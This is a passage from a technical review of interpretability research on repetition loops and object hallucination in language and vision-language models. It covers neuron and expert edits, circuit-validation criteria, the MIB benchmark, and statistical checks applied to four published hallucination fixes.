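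A version that weakened the inversion slightly and amplified a second neuron did better on new outputs. The table shows the final edit for each model. The 26B model divides much of its MLP computation among many small networks called experts, so the researchers disabled three experts instead of editing neurons. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, matching the final edit's kind, size and layer.

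| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new outputs | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron inverted, 1 amplified | 6 → 1 | Only without reasoning |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts disabled | 9 → 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning |

Across the four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. The evidence that the choice of neurons mattered is strongest for E4B, where editing the selected neurons worked better than every random edit, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. For the 26B model, the edit did no better than disabling random experts.

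All 46 loops in the new outputs came from reworded versions of four prompts that the researchers had already used to choose the edits. Two new prompts, asking for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops before or after editing. Allowing for the small number of prompts, the researchers estimate the overall reduction at 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. For each model on its own, the interval includes zero.

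The neuron rankings were also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues analysed six further loops in each model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had selected. Even for loops from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. An edit can therefore reduce loops even if the neurons it changes are not a fixed "loop circuit". They may be some of many places where a small change leads the model to generate different text.

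### Answers that still do not end

Reducing loops did not always improve the answers. On lists with known contents, E2B covered 80% of the items before the edit and 70% after it. It also less often ended its answers naturally. Coverage hardly changed in the other three models.

With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often failed in another way, by correcting themselves over and over. The 31B model, for example, returned to one episode title of *The Wire*, wrote "I am looping" and started the list again. Some of these outputs eventually became exact repetition, but others kept changing their wording, so the loop detector missed them. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lack a fact and can't settle on an answer. Removing the tendency to repeat would not supply the missing fact.

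Preference training can leave the same problem. The researchers used it on Qwen3.5-4B and tested the model on 400 prompts, 181 of which had caused repetition. None caused repetition afterwards, but 113 of the 181 answers still ran to the token limit. Editing 100 neurons instead left 104 repetitive outputs. Of the 111 outputs it corrected, 57 ended naturally. A model that rarely loops can therefore still give answers that never finish, which also matters for transcription models trained to avoid loops.

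These experiments do not show whether the same neurons would matter for a loop that begins with an image. A model listing constellations has to recall each new item, but a model transcribing a page can read the next line from the image, so a loop might instead begin when the model loses track of its position on the page.

### A comparison from speech recognition

In speech recognition, as in document transcription, the correct continuation is in the input. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Whisper transcribes speech with an encoder and a separate decoder, while Qwen2-Audio places the encoded sound before the text in a language model's input. They patched selected components, fully or partly, with activations from a run on white noise, and used zero ablation in other tests. The components included self-attention, which reads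 the text written so far, and cross-attention, through which Whisper's decoder reads the sound.

Glazer and colleagues trace repetition to specific interactions between the encoder and decoder. On their account, a loop in a transcript can involve faulty processing of the input as well as copying of earlier text.

Among vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention, like Whisper, while LLaVA and Qwen-VL resemble Qwen2-Audio. When a page makes Llama 3.2 Vision loop, researchers could patch the model's cross-attention and self-attention separately at the first repeat. If only the cross-attention patch ended the loop, the fault would more likely lie in reading the page than in copying the text.

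## How explanations are validated

Suppose a researcher claims that ten attention heads make a model report forks that aren't in the photograph. If the claim is right, those heads should be enough to produce the error, and the error should disappear without them. Ten random heads should not have the same effect. The result should also hold for photographs and models that the researcher did not use to find the heads. Most explanations of failures in vision-language models have passed only some of these tests. The most common evidence is a fix that reduces hallucination, but such a fix is often equally consistent with several explanations.

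### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The first is faithfulness, the score that Nikankin and colleagues used for their text and image circuits. It is the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers on its own, measured from a baseline with every component replaced. If the logit difference in favour of "Yes" is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit alone and −1 for the baseline, the faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

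A complete circuit includes every component that takes part in the behaviour. To test this, researchers remove the same components $K$ from the circuit and from the full model. The two should change in the same way, whichever part of the circuit they remove:

$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(N \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $N$ the full model.

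A minimal circuit has no unnecessary components. Removing any one of them should change the circuit's behaviour, even if the change appears only after some of the others have been removed.

A circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. If either of two heads is enough to produce an error (an OR gate), a circuit with just one of them reproduces the error and contains nothing superfluous, but the full model still makes the error when that head is removed. Completeness is the hardest property to check because a full test would involve removing every subset of the circuit's components. A circuit of 30 components has more than a billion subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

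### How MIB scores methods for finding circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits instead of judging one circuit at a time. It uses name completion, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with text-only language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Each method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and measures the faithfulness of each. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

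$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $f$ is the faithfulness and $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections. CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD measures how far the circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is a perfect score. If a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer, its faithfulness might be 1.2, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CMD is better for studying hallucination, because the aim is to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

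The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. However, because CMD is an integral over circuit size, circuits with up to 10% of the connections determine only a tenth of the score, although these are the ones a person could hope to understand.

A good score also does not guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested this with a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method overall identified the circuit's connections with an AUROC of 0.71, and a variant reached 0.81. Patching each connection exactly gave only 0.28, worse than random ranking, although the same approach had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2. One reason may be that the effects of single connections do not predict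 what happens when many change together. The researchers also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For 17 + 25, the model should answer 42. If a researcher replaces only the carried digit with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the answer should become 32. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this part than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden state, while a method trained on labelled examples did best. This is another reason not to assume that learned features are the natural units of a circuit.

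*MIB* keeps a private test set, so researchers cannot tune a method to the final questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition based on the benchmark. But the benchmark provides little evidence about errors, because its concept tests leave out every example that the model gets wrong. A method that explains correct arithmetic may not explain why a model describes a fork that is not in the image.

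### When other components take over

Removing a component can cause others to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole attention layers. Their model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of this compensation.

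Some of the compensation after a component's output is removed comes from rescaling. The removal may leave the hidden state with a smaller norm, and the normalisation before the output layer then scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, 2024) describes this effect, along with neurons that respond to the removal.

Suppose a head adds 2 points to the logit for "Yes" when there is no fork in the image. After a researcher removes the head, later components add 1.5 points more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The head looks unimportant even though it supplied 2 points. If the researcher holds the later components at their original outputs during the ablation, the logit falls by the full 2 points. The researcher can also test for compensation by removing the head together with the later components suspected of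 compensating for it.

These studies used text-only models, but the backbone of a vision-language model usually starts as one, so the same problem probably arises there. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component does not contribute to an error. It does show that removing that component alone is a poor way to fix the error.

### Finding a cause and finding a place to edit

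The best place to change a behaviour may not be where it arises. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on facts stored in GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, which restores hidden states in a noisy run, to find the layers that mattered most for recalling each fact, then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a different answer. The tracing results barely predicted which edits would work. Some layers were easier to edit than others, regardless of the tracing results for a given fact.

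An edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. In the same way, an engineer might stop a model from reporting forks by strengthening the visual tokens, weakening a head that favours "fork" or lowering the final score for "Yes". Perhaps at most one of these changes would act on the original cause. Similarly, the best edits to the smallest Gemma 4 model were outside the layers where ablation most affected the loop.

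The finding does not invalidate tracing, because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which states carry information in a particular run, while editing shows which weights can be changed to produce a new answer, so a study that uses only one method has not established what the other would show.

### How much a control can show

A comparison with random components tests whether the chosen ones are special. The random group should have the same number of components from the same layers, and the change should be of the same size, because late layers and large changes often have stronger effects on the answer. The number of random groups matters too. If the chosen group is no different from $R$ random ones, the probability that it has the largest effect of all is

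$$p = \frac{1}{R+1}$$

A chosen group of components that is no different from a random one still has a 50% chance of beating one random group, a 17% chance of beating all of five and a 5% chance of beating all of 19. Beating one random group is therefore weak evidence, however large the difference looks, unless the researcher also knows how much random groups vary.

Searching through many components can also produce false positives. If none of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 attention heads mattered and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about 58 would still appear significant. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00004. Retesting the selected heads on new questions is often more convincing, because it also shows how much of the original effect was luck. The same applies to layers, steering strengths and prompts that the researcher chose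 by comparing results.

Null results need an interval as well. Take Zhang's 50 patching trials on LLaVA without a corrected answer. If the true rate of change is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no changes is $(1-p)^{50}$. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 7.1\%$$

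The result is therefore consistent with a patch that corrects one answer in 15. A researcher would need about 370 trials without a change to lower the upper limit to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so 50 questions about five photographs would provide weaker evidence than 50 questions about 50 different photographs.

A second method helps if it has different weaknesses from the first. For example, the evidence for attention heads chosen by patching between matched photographs is more convincing if removing those heads also changes the model's output. Two methods that rely on the same labels or the same noisy images provide less support than they seem to.

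Tests on other models and other kinds of error show how far an explanation extends. If it doesn't generalise, a few attention heads in one model can't be called the cause of hallucination in general. The explanation can still be correct for the model and error originally studied, since models with different backbones may make the same mistake in different ways.

### Four fixes for four supposed causes

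Researchers often present a successful fix as evidence for the proposed mechanism behind it. Four recent methods reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining it, and each was based on a different proposed cause.

- Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, assume that visual information fades as a caption gets longer. Their method, VISTA, subtracts the hidden state for a prompt without the image from the one with it, and adds the difference at every layer. It also mixes token scores from the five layers before the last into the final scores.
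- Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, assume that largely separate heads handle truthfulness and visual perception. They steer each set with its own vector and choose the truthfulness vector to suit the topic of the question.
- Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, assume that information from text positions overrides information from visual tokens within a head. They weaken the text part in selected heads where the two conflict.
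- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Introspection*, assume that models trust language priors with too much confidence. They find the relevant region of the image, make one picture with only that region and one with only the background, and steer towards the first.

The table shows each method's main result on open-ended answers from LLaVA-1.5. The first three rows give the share of captions with a hallucinated object, and the last gives the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions.

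| Method | Before | After | Data used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 46.4% | 20.4% | 100 separate photographs |
| Dynamic steering | 51.0% | 30.8% | Not stated |
| Causal Route Gating | 52.8% | 34.2% | Each benchmark separately |
| Vision-Language Introspection | 58.3% | 45.6% | A validation set |

These are large improvements, and the first three exceed what most published fixes achieve on POPE. But the four supposed causes can't all be the main reason for the same model's errors. The gains show that many kinds of change can reduce hallucination. In the comparison by Li, Shi and colleagues, an older method that increases attention to the image reduced the hallucination rate from 46.4% to 22.8%, nearly as much as VISTA did.

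### Whether the fixes support their mechanisms

The evidence for fading visual information comes from the logit lens. As captions went on, words for visible objects fell in the model's ranking and words for hallucinated ones rose. Part of this could happen because a model is less likely to name an object, such as a plate, that it has just mentioned. Visible objects that the caption never mentioned still ranked around 5,000th among 32,000 tokens, which Li, Shi and colleagues consider relatively high, but a word at that rank is far from being chosen. Adding the image vector strengthens visual information, so it could help whether or not that information had faded.

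The second part of VISTA fits its explanation poorly. The researchers found that words for objects and attributes peak in the second-to-last layer, so mixing in that layer's scores should help. At the chosen mixing strength, 62% of captions still contained a hallucinated object when only that layer was used, compared with 43% when five layers were averaged.

In the second study, the truthfulness and perception heads lie mostly in layers 30 and 31. Yin and colleagues found the perception heads by comparing a clear photograph and a true list of objects with a noisy photograph and a false list. Because both the image and the text changed, a head could be selected for responding to the false list rather than to the noisy photograph. On a set of adversarial yes/no questions, either vector alone improved accuracy about as much as both together. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.7% with both vectors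 or the truthfulness vector alone, and to 81.4% with the perception vector alone. On captions, the truthfulness vector had the larger effect, and using both was best.

Reversing the vectors made answers worse, which shows that their direction matters. Yin and colleagues do not report steering random heads, so it is less clear that the choice of heads matters. Steering with the truthfulness vectors raised F1 on AMBER from 71.2% to 87.2%. The team built these vectors partly from AMBER, but this overlap explains little of the gain, because vectors built from two other datasets reached 86.0% and 86.9%.

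The route method has a more precise basis. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so it divides exactly into two parts:

$$o = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_j v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention to position $j$ and $v_j$ the value vector there. Cheng and colleagues estimate from slopes whether each part raises or lowers the score of the current answer. On 50 examples, they compared these estimates with the effects of actually switching the parts off, and the signs of both parts were right in 86.7% of cases.

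However, Salazar and colleagues found that text positions can hold information that earlier layers took from the image, so the text part is not the same as a language prior. Conflict between the two parts may also be very common. On one POPE split, the image part lowered the score in 50.3% of cases. If the signs of the two parts were unrelated, the two parts would conflict in half of the heads on any question, including those the model answers correctly.

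Cheng and colleagues regard attention heads in which the text supports the current word and the image opposes it as a sign of hallucination. Weakening the text's contribution in only these heads reduced the share of hallucinated captions from 52.8% to 34.7%. Weakening it in only the heads with the opposite conflict reduced the share to 35.2%. Weakening the text's contribution in many heads might therefore help regardless of the type of conflict. Applying the same change to random heads in the same layers would test this.

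The fourth method's trigger does not match the fault it is meant to correct. Liu, Yang and colleagues compare the model's predictions with and without the image and intervene if the two differ enough. But if a language prior fully determines the answer, the predictions are the same and the method does nothing. A large difference means the image influenced the answer. In one of their examples, this difference peaks at the word "yellow", which correctly describes a fire hydrant.

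Another part of this method lowers the model's confidence by dividing all the logits by the same positive number. This cannot change which token is most likely, and the model always outputs the most likely token in these experiments. Yet removing this step raised the hallucination rate by 1.5 percentage points in the reported test. The difference must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs, and it is a reason for caution about small effects on 96 questions. For Qwen3-VL, the whole method reduced the number of hallucinated answers from 39 to 33.

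### When a model only says "no" more often

A general shift towards answering "no" can greatly reduce hallucination and still raise accuracy. For example, a test might have 500 questions about objects that are present and 500 about objects that are absent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the object is present | 450 (90%) | 425 (85%) |
| "Yes" when the object is absent | 65 (13%) | 30 (6%) |
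| Correct answers | 885 (88.5%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Better visual grounding could explain the 54% drop in invented objects and the one-point rise in accuracy, but so could lowering the "Yes" logit by the same amount on every question. If the fix subtracts 0.5 from that logit, every "yes" that led by less than 0.5 becomes a "no". If 25 of these answers were about present objects and 35 about absent ones, the result matches the table exactly. The net gain of ten correct answers would then mean only that the model had been slightly too willing to say "yes".

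The logit differences across all questions can separate the two explanations. A constant shift does not change how the questions rank by logit difference, so the AUROC for distinguishing present from absent objects stays the same, whereas a higher AUROC means the model has become better at telling them apart. Researchers can also lower the "Yes" logit in the original model until it, too, recognises 85% of the present objects. If it then wrongly answers "Yes" to 6% of the questions about absent objects, the fix is no better than a constant shift, but if the figure is 9%, the fix accounts for a further 3-point reduction in these errors.

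Published papers rarely include the logits, but a rough measure needs only the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{true "yes" rate}) - z(\text{false "yes" rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example, $d'$ rises from 2.41 to 2.59. The measure assumes that the scores for present and absent objects form bell curves of the same width. If they don't, a constant shift could also raise $d'$.

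Researchers can also test an explanation with questions that avoid "yes" and "no", such as asking which of two objects is in the picture and varying their order. Another test compares matched photographs with and without an object. Better grounding should widen the gap between the answer scores for the two photographs, while a constant shift in scores would leave it unchanged.

VISTA's results on POPE resemble the example. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.2%. The reported averages imply that the model answered "yes" less often both when the object was present (from roughly 90% to 87%) and when it was absent (from roughly 20% to 15%). Li, Shi and colleagues reduced the steering strength from 0.17 to 0.01 for this test because visual information has no time to fade in a one-word answer. The POPE gain therefore provides little support for their explanation.

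A shift towards "yes" can improve accuracy in the same way. With dynamic steering, the older Qwen-VL model's accuracy on POPE rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. The figures from Yin and colleagues imply that it recognised 87% of present objects instead of 73%, but also wrongly reported 12% of absent ones instead of 5%. Because $d'$ hardly changed (2.22 to 2.31), much of the improvement could come from reducing the model's bias towards "no".

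Causal Route Gating did better by this test. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA's true "yes" rate rose from about 73% to 80% while its false "yes" rate fell from about 15% to 11%, a combination that no constant shift can produce. However, Cheng and colleagues chose the method's settings separately for each split, which weakens this evidence. Some of their other figures conflict. For Qwen2.5-VL on the random split, they report an accuracy of 91.5% and an F1 of 89.2%, but on a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, that accuracy requires an F1 of at least 90.6%.

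The equivalent check for captions is whether the model now mentions fewer objects. With Causal Route Gating, LLaVA's captions became slightly longer and covered about the same share of the objects present, so brevity does not explain the gain. Yin and colleagues report neither length nor coverage. With their method, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by a quarter, while the share of captions containing at least one hallucinated object fell by 40%. Shorter captions would produce that difference, but it could also arise if the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer captions.

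### The main studies against these checks

In the table, "new data" means data the researchers did not use to choose components or settings, and "second method" means a different kind of evidence for the same mechanism. "Partly" covers checks that were incomplete or applied to only some of the claims. A dash marks a check whose status is hard to judge.

| Study | Random components | New data | Second method | Other models | Other errors |
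|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, on POPE errors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rudman and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang, Xiong and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
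| Li, Shi and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
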